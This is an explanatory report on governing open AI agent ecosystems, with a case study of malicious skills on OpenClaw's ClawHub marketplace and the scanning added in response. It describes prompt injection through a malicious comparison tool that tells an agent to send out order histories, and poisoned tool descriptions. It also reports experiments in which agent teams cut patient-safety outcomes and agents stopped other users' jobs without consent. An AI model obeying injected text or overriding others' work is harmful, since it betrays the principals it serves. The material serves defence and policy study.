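# Governing open AI agent ecosystems: the questions technical defences leave to institutions

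## What an open agent ecosystem is and how it is defended

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and carries out actions towards a goal, using tools and reacting to the results. Companies use agents to write code, process claims and answer customers, and consumers have begun to use them to compare products and book travel. When agents belonging to many different people and companies interact on the public internet, they form an open agent ecosystem. They share tool directories, websites and payment services, and no single authority governs them all. Engineers have developed a number of defences for these ecosystems. Other problems, such as who vets a shared tool or who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, are for institutions to settle, and distinguishing them from technical problems takes some knowledge of the engineering.

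### Agents and the parties behind them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which a model plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. A model that answers a question once and stops is not an agent under this definition. Two pieces of software surround the model. The harness runs the loop by turning the model's output into actions and feeding the outcomes back, and it can hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold supplies tools, memory and access to outside services.

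An agent's tools limit what it can do. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, or gives it a browser or code tool along with the login details. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 public tools that developers had released for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. Some of these tools only read data or help with reasoning, while others make changes, such as editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Tools that make changes rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether anyone ran the tool.

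Several parties are involved in an agent's work. Suppose a company's office manager asks an agent to buy twenty monitors within a budget. The developer is the firm that trained the model inside the agent. The deployer is the party that set the agent running, and the principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The company fills both of these roles here, but different parties can hold them. If a shop rents a customer-service agent from a specialist supplier, the shop may be the principal, while the supplier is the deployer and a third firm is the developer. Infrastructure operators run the systems that many agents rely on, such as tool directories, identity services, marketplaces and payment networks.

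Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that has no way to compare monitors, so it searches a public directory, finds a "product comparison" tool that nobody at the company has heard of, and connects to it. They warn that the tool may skew its comparisons or secretly collect the data that pass through it. The tool's reply may also contain a prompt injection, which is text planted so that the agent treats it as an instruction. AI also helps write tools like these. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new tool servers in January 2025 and in 62% thirteen months later.

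### Three tiers of governance

How much the company can do about any of this depends on the rules that bind the agents and services it deals with. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who governs | What a deployer controls | Grounds for trusting another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | All the agents, their permissions and the systems they share | The organisation set the agent up itself |
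| Federated governance | Several organisations follow agreed rules | Its own agents, plus whatever the shared rules let it demand of others | A shared framework or a mediator vouches for it |
| Open environment | No one governs the whole | Its own agents, and the choice of whom they deal with | Verification where it exists, otherwise none |

Coding agents at work on a company's private code belong to the first tier. If they misbehave, the company can inspect them, redesign them or switch them off. The Gradient researchers compare the second tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow one international framework. Walmart already uses agents from a firm called Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits. Humans still negotiate for the suppliers, but if they used agents too,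 the example would fully fit the second tier. A deployer that moves up to this tier loses the power to undo things alone, because reversing its agent's commitment to another firm takes that firm's cooperation, a contract clause or a court.

The monitor-buying agent enters the third tier when it connects to the unknown tool. It is there because the company let it use public directories, regardless of how capable it is. A company can also enter this tier by accident. If it builds a chatbot for human customers and one of them sends an agent instead, the chatbot is dealing with an agent that nobody at the company governs. A single errand can cross all three tiers, since the purchasing agent is subject to company policy inside the company, to a marketplace's terms at the checkout, and to nobody's rules in the public directory.

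A deployer that chooses to operate in an open ecosystem has two broad options. It can give the agent few tools and narrow goals, which makes the agent less useful. Or it can adopt voluntary standards and have the agent look for counterparties that follow the same ones. The second option is a form of polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities work in one domain and none is in charge. It needs identity registers and reputation systems that many parties trust, and Reid and colleagues judge most of these immature.

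### How many agents are in the open

Automated traffic makes up about half of all web traffic. *terms.txt* (2026) gives the security firm Imperva's estimates, 51% in 2024 and above 53% in 2025, and cautions that they do not isolate agents. Most AI traffic comes from programs that copy pages. HUMAN Security's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* attributes 67.5% of it to crawlers that gather training data, 31.9% to scrapers, and only about 1.7% to agents that navigate pages and fill in forms. HUMAN Security also found that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, as Fortune (2026) reported in July, but agents' small share implies that this growth started from almost nothing.

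*Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) gives the most direct count. Of 9.8 million visitors to the sites Packer measured over thirty days in autumn 2026, 0.2% were agents and 44% were other bots. Excluding those bots, about one visitor in 300 was an agent. Packer sells agent detection, so a low number does not serve his interest. However, his sample is small and covers only agents that operate a real browser. It misses agents that call tools directly, as the purchasing agent does when it queries the comparison service.

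Agent traffic has grown fast since new consumer products arrived in September. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that HUMAN Security recorded 2.6 times as much agent traffic in October as in September, and about eight times as much as in August. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched on September 8, sent 59% of the requests, and Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%. More than ten million people in the United States and Canada have set up Muse, and about a quarter of them use it on a given day. The traffic figures cover only HUMAN Security's customers, but they suggest that two companies' design decisions now shape most of the browsing that agents do in shops.

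These agents mostly browse. In October, 85% of their requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached a checkout. A Microsoft study that Packer describes found a checkout visit in 25% of agent sessions. Both figures can be true because a single session contains many requests.

Businesses have been more cautious than consumers, who can install a personal agent such as the open-source OpenClaw without a risk department's approval. In mid-2026, the Gradient researchers found that companies used agents mainly for internal work that a person or a test could check, and for narrow customer-facing jobs. Few had deliberately connected agents to one another. In the open, then, one person's agent probably still deals mostly with websites built for people, and much more rarely with unfamiliar agents.

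The supply of tools is already large and unstable. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a May 2026 scan that found more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints on the internet. Its own measurements in July confirmed about 640 active servers, which is a lower bound. Of the 464 servers confirmed in one run, 193 were missing from the next run three days later. This turnover may be a bigger problem for vetting tools than the total number.

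### One purchase, seven defences

Some defences help the party that installs them whatever others do, while others are useless until more parties adopt them. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, put the ability to intervene in an agent's actions or roll them back in the first group, and agent identifiers in the second. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent system into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The monitor purchase illustrates the defences one by one, not how they perform in combination.

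Suppose the comparison tool is malicious. It overrates one seller's monitors, and its reply includes a request that the agent send the company's order history to an outside address.

Tool signing applies before the agent connects to a tool. The tool's publisher uses a secret key to compute a digital signature over each release, the directory offers a way to check it, and the agent's harness runs the check before it calls the tool. If all three do their part and the publisher keeps the key safe, nobody else can alter or replace the release without detection. A valid signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest, since a publisher who built the comparison tool to steal order histories can still sign it. Signing also protects less when a tool runs on a remote server, because the signature covers the released code while the agent receives whatever the server returns that day. In one scenario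 that Reid and colleagues describe, an attacker takes over such a server, and the tool keeps returning the expected data with instructions hidden in it.

Cryptographic identity uses the same mathematics to identify the parties. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator signs its web requests so that a site can check who sent them. A verifiable credential goes further by letting an issuer vouch for a claim about the agent, such as who its principal is. Chan and colleagues describe binding an agent to a legal identity in two steps, first authenticating the person or company and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. They compare the result to a car's number plate, which can be traced to a driver without displaying the driver's name. This kind of identity makes impersonation hard. If each agent can be traced to a verified principal, it also exposes Sybil attacks,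 in which one party poses as many.

The deployer has to attach the credential, counterparties have to check it, and both have to trust the issuer. The technical standards are mature, according to Reid and colleagues, but no widely trusted issuer exists for agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that a fifth to a quarter of sites already refuse agents that say who they are but cannot prove it, while admitting Anthropic's verified page-fetcher. A few intermediaries that filter traffic for many sites decide which agents to refuse. In the monitor purchase, identity mostly helps the shop, which learns whose agent has arrived. The company would learn who operates the comparison tool if the operator had a credential, but that would not make the ratings more honest.

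Once the tool replies, the company can protect itself without anyone's help by treating the reply as untrusted. It configures the harness to remove or quarantine anything that resembles an instruction and to accept only a fixed set of fields, such as model, price, rating and delivery date. The sentence about order histories fits none of these fields, so the harness drops it. This method requires software to tell instructions from data, which is easy for a price but hard for a product description, because a description is free text and can contain anything. Reid and colleagues describe a stricter design against leaks, in which the model writes a short program for the task and never handles the data itself. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any flow to an unauthorised destination. The false ratings get through both versions because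 they are the right type of data in the right field.

If the planted sentence does reach the model, perhaps inside a product description, the outcome depends on how the model was trained. Developers train models to follow the user and to disregard instructions that arrive by other routes. Only the developer can do this properly. Every deployer of the model benefits, but Stein notes that a flaw in a widely used model carries over to every agent built on it. Training also works best against attacks like the ones the developer foresaw. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Wang and colleagues in which poisoned tool descriptions proved highly effective against agents, and a 2026 experiment in which one persuasive adversary lowered the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points. They attribute the second result partly to training itself, which makes models inclined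 to cooperate. Newer models may well do better on both tests, but a deployer cannot verify from the outside how a model will handle an attack nobody has tried yet.

Least privilege and sandboxing limit the damage when the model does obey. Under least privilege, the deployer grants only the permissions the task requires. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that keeps the agent from reaching other files or networks. An agent that buys monitors needs product search and a payment method with a spending limit. It doesn't need the order archive, and without access to it, the agent cannot send its contents to anyone. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the second should receive even fewer permissions.

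The deployer must know in advance what the task will involve, but people value general-purpose agents for handling unforeseen situations. The Gradient researchers report that many agent projects never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve a system whose possible actions they cannot list; the usual remedy is to limit what the agent can do until they can. Chu raises a different problem, that actions the deployer allowed individually can cause harm in combination. The purchase is a simpler case, because the company has to let the agent buy monitors and the false ratings exploit that permission.

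Rate limits cap how often an agent may act, how much it may spend and how many tool calls it may make. A deployer can set them for its own agents, and a shop or directory can set them for its visitors. Reid and colleagues compare them to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange, and concede that the thresholds are difficult to choose. A limit stops an agent stuck in a loop from ordering monitors all night. It doesn't prevent a single order for twenty overpriced monitors, because any limit low enough to block that order would also stop the agent from doing its job. Limits on visitors also depend on identity, because a visitor who uses several names gets a separate allowance for each.

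Logging and monitoring cover the whole task and matter most after it ends. The deployer records each action, message and intermediate result, ideally along with what the agent inferred from the material it received, so that an investigator can find where an error entered. Automated monitors can flag unusual entries as they occur. Much of the value depends on people reading what the system flags, but people who face a stream of approval requests tend to approve them with little scrutiny. As one remedy, the Gradient researchers suggest planting known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

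The monitors could see from a good log that the agent found the tool, received a ranking and bought from the top-ranked seller. The tool operator would hold any record of how the tool produced the ranking, but the company has no contract with that operator and may not know who it is.

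## What combined defences achieve and what they leave unsettled

In the monitor purchase, the malicious tool gets the order history only if the same attack gets past the field check, the model's training and the limits on the agent's permissions. Engineers call this layering defence in depth.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue for layered defences in large populations of interacting agents. They expect no single measure to be enough, so they combine market rules, safeguards inside each agent, monitoring and regulation. Their approach depends on the layers' failures being "largely uncorrelated".

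### Layers that fail together

Suppose three layers of defence each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next, so 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 2% of attacks have some feature that defeats all three layers at once, while each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall. Each layer must then miss about 8.16% of the other 98%, because 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816 is about 0.10. If those remaining misses are independent, the three layers together miss 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³, or about 2.05% of attacks. That is roughly twenty times the 0.1% missed by three fully independent layers, yet testing each layer separately would give the same 10% in both cases. Adding more layers with the same weakness hardly helps, since a fourth would lower the total only to about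 2.004%, whereas a fourth fully independent layer would have cut 0.1% to 0.01%.

These percentages are invented for illustration. Real ones would be unstable, because an attacker who discovers the shared weakness will use it in far more than 2% of attempts.

One likely reason for several defences to fail together is that they run on the same model. A deployer may find it cheapest to use one model for the agent, the filter that screens tool replies and the monitor that reads the logs, and text that misleads one of them then has a good chance of misleading the others. The same thing can happen across deployers. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in one agent's specification recurs identically in every agent started from it, and that no deployer in an open environment can see how many others rely on the same model. Tomašev and colleagues mention one advantage of this uniformity, that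 copies of one base model may be less misaligned with each other, but agreement among copies is weak evidence that they are right.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) illustrates the problem without any attacker. Nine agents each had to pick one of two services with limited capacity. They received identical prompts and could not see one another's choices, so all their choices came from the same distribution. In one version, the prompt included a record of a recent success at service A. Finishing the maximum of eight jobs still required some agents to use the other service. When all nine followed the evidence to A, the group finished fewer jobs than the average of 7.29 it would have finished if each agent had chosen randomly, with a 0.81 probability of picking A. The experiment did not test defences, but a deployer who asks three copies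 of a model to check one another faces a similar difficulty.

Layers can also share an assumption. The false ratings in the monitor purchase get past every layer because none was designed to catch false information that is correctly formatted. One layer's failure can also weaken the next. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, trace how an attack can move from the material an agent reads to its actions, then into its stored memory, and from there to other systems. They conclude that many existing defences suit isolated components and are poorly suited to this kind of spread.

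A deployer can partly address these problems by using a different model for the monitor than for the agent, and by including checks that involve no model, such as a fixed spending limit. It has much less influence over agents that belong to other people.

### Agents outside the defences

Coverage is the share of the agent population to which a defence applies. Suppose that 80% of agents have the three independent layers, which together miss 0.1% of attacks, and that every attack on the remaining 20% succeeds. If attackers spread their attempts evenly across all agents, the share that succeeds is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2008, or 20.08%. Reducing the layers' miss rate to 0.01% lowers this only to 20.008%, while extending the original layers to 90% of agents lowers it to 10.09%.

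The calculation is crude, because real agents without these layers would resist some attacks, and real attackers would look for the weak agents instead of spreading their attempts evenly. The other 20% matter even to a careful deployer whose own agents fall to only one attack in a thousand, because they use what other agents produce. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation that has rigorously vetted its own agents can still be harmed through a shared tool directory, or through market and reputation signals that compromised agents have distorted.

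The coverage of voluntary schemes has been described as "incomplete by construction". Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer, and no platform has an incentive to serve agents it does not control.

### Safe agents in unsafe combinations

Even with full coverage, defences that make each agent safe by itself do not make every combination of agents safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this for a simple model of what agents can do. In the model, an agent holds a set of capabilities, and rules determine which capabilities together produce another. The closure of a set is everything an agent can obtain from it by applying the rules until they yield nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities. The theorem states that two sets can each be safe while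 their union is unsafe.

The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule: u₁ and u₂ together produce f, which is forbidden. For instance, u₁ might be reading customer records, u₂ sending files outside the company, and f sending customer records outside the company. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot reach f, so each passes inspection on its own, but the two agents can reach f if they pool their capabilities. This failure depends on the rule requiring two capabilities at once; if every rule required only one, combining two safe sets of capabilities would always be safe.

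Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. The paper's contribution is to apply it to AI agents, where people often approve components one at a time. It assumes that the list of forbidden capabilities is fixed, that an agent never loses a capability, and that a rule always takes effect when its conditions hold. But real agents make mistakes, refuse requests and lose permissions. Spera leaves open what happens when rules take effect only some of the time, or when an attacker adds new rules. The theorem applies only to agents that pool their capabilities.

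It also does not show how often dangerous combinations occur. In 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, Spera found that 42.6% included at least one step that required several capabilities together. This measures how common such steps are, and most of them may be harmless. An automated rule identified many of these steps, and Spera has yet to finish replicating the result on two further datasets.

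More encouragingly, the same paper proves that anyone who knows the rules and every agent's capabilities can check whether the combined set contains any of the smallest unsafe combinations. Working out those combinations can be very slow, but it has to happen only once, and each later check is fast. A company could do this for its own agents. In an open environment, nobody holds the full list of capabilities, and deployers may have commercial reasons to keep theirs private, so somebody would need the right to demand the list before the check could be run.

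### What happened when agents worked in teams

The theorem is about what agents could do together, but several experiments from 2026 measured how they behaved, with no attacker involved. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why.

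In one of their tasks, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The two goals in the instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, so no program could meet both goals, and the agents had to decide how much of each to give up. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. The researchers tested five models and ran each arrangement about thirty times.

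With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against gaining views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A deployer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

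Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to fix it when they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The explanation is weaker for the recommender, where for only one model did the behaviours consistently account for part of the gap.

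Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. On the sepsis task, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and name one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This works where one party controls the whole team, but in an open environment nobody can authorise one company's agent to rewrite another company's files.

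In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) came somewhat closer to an open environment by giving each user a separate agent. Their 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge changes before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placing a joint order or booking. In each setting, they compared a team of separate agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. They used up to five models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

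Teams generally did worse than the coordinator, though the size of the gap varied by model and setting. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible outcome even though they could message one another, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams left more of the work undone. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. The agent that placed a joint order had almost always been sent the relevant request, but in only 47% to 67% of runs did it have the request in view when it placed the order.

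Different settings needed different remedies. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. For joint orders, the researchers added a platform check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 orders, 73% succeeded with the check and 46% without it. Letting only a lead agent check out made little difference to joint orders, although having a lead helped with the computing budget. Paliskara and colleagues caution that a lead or added guidance may not always be available in shared workspaces.

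Even these settings are very different from the open internet. The researchers controlled the platform and every agent on it, gave no agent the job of attacking another, and made resources scarce, so the percentages probably would not hold there. The remedies are more informative, because each required someone who could appoint a lead, instruct all the agents or change the platform.

### What defences for OpenClaw cover

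OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, can be extended with skills, which are add-ons of instructions or code that third parties often write. Users install skills themselves, frequently without any central review, so OpenClaw's defences have to deal with untrusted tools as well as untrusted text. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compared five of these defences against four properties that they argue a secure agent needs all at once:

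- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from the authenticated user.
- Data flow integrity: sensitive data go only to permitted destinations.
- Judgment integrity: manipulative material that is irrelevant to the task does not change the agent's decisions.
- Tool integrity: a skill does only what it declares.

| Defence | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
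| NemoClaw | None | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| SeClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| SecureClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

"Partial" means that a defence has a relevant mechanism but cannot guarantee the property. Two defences with the same rating may differ greatly in strength. Qu and colleagues assessed designs and did not run attacks, so the table does not show how many attacks each defence would stop. Combining several of these defences would probably make a user safer, but it would still not guarantee any of the four properties.

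Better engineering could improve the results in some columns more than others. Qu and colleagues judge that CaMeL, a defence for agents in general, already guarantees instruction and data flow integrity when the tools are trustworthy. It does so by planning actions from the user's request alone, which makes the agent less useful for tasks where the next step depends on what it reads. Someone must also write a data flow policy for each tool, which becomes impractical with thousands of third-party skills. Sandboxes and code analysis limit the damage a bad skill can do but cannot ensure that skills behave as declared.

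Judgment integrity is the hardest of the four. Qu and colleagues define it as J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where J is the agent's decision, q the user's request, d the material the agent must read, and δ any addition that does not change the correct answer. An agent that ranks products has to read the product information, so a filter cannot simply remove whatever might mislead it. The definition arguably does not cover the false ratings in the monitor purchase. An agent that meets it would resist irrelevant persuasion but could still reason correctly from false figures and buy the wrong monitors, so somebody has to find out whether the tool's operator is honest.

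### How far better engineering could go

These may be the problems of a young technology, and secure defaults in popular software might solve most of them. There is good evidence for this. A few instructions were enough for the clinic teams to outperform the coordinator, and one platform check recovered many of the failed orders. Defaults also raise coverage without any action from users. In the coverage calculation, extending the three layers from 80% to 99% of agents would cut successful attacks from 20.08% to about 1.1%. Since most of the agent traffic HUMAN Security records comes from Meta and OpenAI, those two companies could protect a large share of consumer agents by changing their products.

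The web offers a precedent in Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections. Reid and colleagues describe how its use became nearly universal, but say that no single party has the standing or funding to play the same role for agents. Let's Encrypt succeeded partly through engineering and partly because an organisation took on the job and others accepted its certificates.

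Defaults do not bind a deployer who writes its own software or switches them off, as a malicious deployer has reason to do. They also give considerable power to the companies that set them, because someone must decide which tools or agents count as verified before a default can block the rest. Even if defaults make failures rarer, some will remain. If agents made ten million purchases a day and only one in 100,000 went wrong, a hundred buyers a day would need to know who pays.

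### What someone with authority has to decide

Engineering can still reduce correlated failures, raise coverage, test combinations of agents whose capabilities are known, and make records more useful. Seven other questions need a decision that other parties will accept or must obey.

| Question | What engineering can supply | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Signatures, scans and sandbox tests | Which tools a directory admits, and when to withdraw one |
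| Identity | Credentials that link an agent to its principal | Who issues and revokes credentials, and on what proof |
| Loss | Spending limits and records of what the buyer approved | Who bears the cost of a bad purchase |
| Liability | Logs that help trace an action | Who answers in law for harm, including harm to strangers |
| Halting | Off switches and automatic circuit breakers | Who may order a stop across several operators |
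| Terms of entry | Automated checks on agents that want to join | What an agent must prove or accept before it can take part |
| Compulsion | Ways to detect who is not complying | Who can bind parties that refuse to join |

The two columns sometimes overlap. A scan can show that a skill sends data to an advertising company, but a directory's operator has to judge whether that is acceptable. Revoking an identity also raises both kinds of problem. Reid and colleagues note that, without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. The usual workaround is to give credentials short expiry dates, which works badly for long-running agents. Engineers may find a better method, but someone would still have to decide who is entitled to revoke a credential and how its holder could appeal.

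Who bears a loss and who is legally liable for it are overlapping questions, but they can have different answers. Members of a payment network can agree in advance which of them absorbs a disputed charge, whoever was at fault. Liability also covers people who never joined such an agreement. Anita Srinivasan (2026), in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that the liability rules now taking shape assume a single agent, whereas one request may pass through agents built by several companies. Even complete logs may not settle who is liable in such a case. Reid and colleagues warn that some harms result from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor for the injured person to pursue.

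Halting also involves a gap between what operators can do technically and what they have the authority to do. An operator can install circuit breakers on its own systems, and software directories already withdraw faulty releases. But when a failure spreads through several registries and marketplaces, no single operator can stop it. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it ordered a wide halt that interrupted other people's business.

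A marketplace can set terms of entry and expel agents that break them, as long as agents have something to gain by joining. Its rules do not apply to a deployer that stays outside, and such deployers account for most of the remaining risk in the coverage calculation. Governments can compel such a deployer, but only if they can identify it and it is within their jurisdiction.

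## OpenClaw's skill marketplace: who vets and withdraws shared tools

OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, has a public skill marketplace called ClawHub. In the marketplace's first weeks, almost anyone could publish there, and criminals did. ClawHub has since added several layers of automated screening, but people still have to decide what counts as a bad skill, who checks the doubtful ones and who warns a skill's users if it turns out to be malicious.

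### From weekend project to marketplace

Published dates for OpenClaw's release range from late 2025 to January 2026, mainly because the software kept changing its name. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025, as a weekend project for controlling a computer through WhatsApp messages. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as November 24, and Willison (2026) dates the first entry in the project's code history to the following day. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) also puts the public release in November. After Anthropic's lawyers objected to a name that played on "Claude", Steinberger renamed the software Moltbot and then, at the end of January 2026, OpenClaw.

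By the time of the last renaming, OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to follow. Li and colleagues report over 360,000 stars and more than three million monthly users by late April. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and the project announced a foundation to look after the software.

ClawHub grew just as fast. Li and colleagues date its debut to January 29, but it must have been accepting uploads by January 27, when the first known malicious skill appeared. It held 2,857 skills at the start of February and more than 40,000 in late April. Yang, Ying and colleagues collected 85,130 skills for their November 2026 study, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*.

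### How a skill reaches an agent

A skill is a folder whose main file contains a short description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. Publishers upload skills to the ClawHub catalogue, and users install them from there. When a skill's description looks relevant to a task, the agent loads the full instructions and follows them with its own permissions. On a standard OpenClaw installation in March 2026, those were the permissions of the user's account on the computer.

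In January 2026, ClawHub checked only that a skill's publisher had a GitHub account at least a week old. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, blames this open policy for what followed. Users could read a skill's files before installing it, but this took patience and knowledge of what to look for. OpenClaw also requested approval before running certain commands, but Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment that most users had turned these requests off.

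### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first malicious skill that Antiy traced went up on January 27, 2026. A few more followed over the next two days. On January 31, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

The security company Koi disclosed the campaign on February 1 and named it ClawHavoc. (Li and colleagues give February 7, which cannot be right, because Antiy had described the disclosure by February 5.) Koi had audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace, and reported in *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to one campaign.

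According to a February 3 advisory, the project had removed the skills by hand. Two days later, Antiy could still access 60 malicious packages, all from one account. Antiy also searched ClawHub's history and counted 1,184 malicious packages from twelve accounts. Two of those accounts had uploaded 90% of the packages. By February 16, when the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills, Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

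These totals are hard to compare. Antiy's includes packages that ClawHub had already deleted. *Technical Report* (2026), which used an older copy of the marketplace, reports only 76 malicious skills, but the researchers confirmed each one by hand and did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged. They also counted republished copies of the same skill separately.

The harm is even less certain, as the number of victims and the amount of money they lost remain unknown. The malware could steal passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys people use to pay for AI services. The 60 packages that Antiy found still online had 14,285 downloads in total, but a download does not show that anyone ran the malware, and some downloaders may have been researchers. The figure also leaves out more than 1,100 other packages.

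### What ClawHub changed

Steinberger first added a way for users to report skills. Each logged-in user may have up to 20 reports open at once, and ClawHub automatically hides any skill that three different users report. Antiy called this necessary but far from sufficient. One person with three accounts could also abuse the system to hide up to 20 competitors' skills, a small Sybil attack.

Automated scanning followed within days, Underhill (2026) reported on February 9 in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*. VirusTotal is a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. Under the procedure OpenClaw announced, VirusTotal compares each new skill with its records of known malware, and a language model examines what the skill does. ClawHub then approves skills that look harmless, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones.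 It rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned that antivirus programs might not recognise a skill that misleads an agent in plain language.

By the end of May, ClawHub had a broader system called ClawScan, though signing skills was still only a proposal. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, describes ClawScan as a combination of three scanners. VirusTotal looks for malware, a second program searches for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses what a skill tells the agent to do and what powers it needs. A language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious based on the scanners' findings and information about the skill's origin.

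Some protection came from outside the marketplace. NanoClaw, a derivative of OpenClaw, runs each agent in a container, a type of sandbox. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists other agents of this kind that have sandboxes. Isolation helps even when every reviewer has missed a bad skill, but it doesn't protect people who run OpenClaw without it.

Koi released Clawdex, a standalone skill that checks other skills against Koi's list of malicious ones, before and after installation. By mid-February, Koi had found malicious skills on ClawHub that posed as security scanners, so users looking for protection there have to vet the scanners too.

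### What the measurements show

On May 31, ClawScan had verdicts for 67,453 skills. It rated 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious. Koc and colleagues caution that these automated labels do not estimate how many skills are actually malicious. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it.

The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner, and any two scanners overlapped on at most 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged. Koc and colleagues attribute this to the scanners examining different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ended up with a malicious verdict and 13% of those with a suspicious verdict, while SkillSpector flagged 7% and 75% respectively. This supports using several scanners, but someone then has to decide how much weight to give each one.

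Some of the labels are closer to policy than to malware detection. ClawScan rated a remote-control skill for Roku televisions suspicious because it included ways to send commands that its description did not properly disclose, although a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it for a genuine purpose. It rated another skill malicious for openly helping agents get past websites' bot detection. Refusing to distribute that skill is reasonable, but the person who installs it may get what they wanted, so the refusal is a decision about which uses the marketplace will support.

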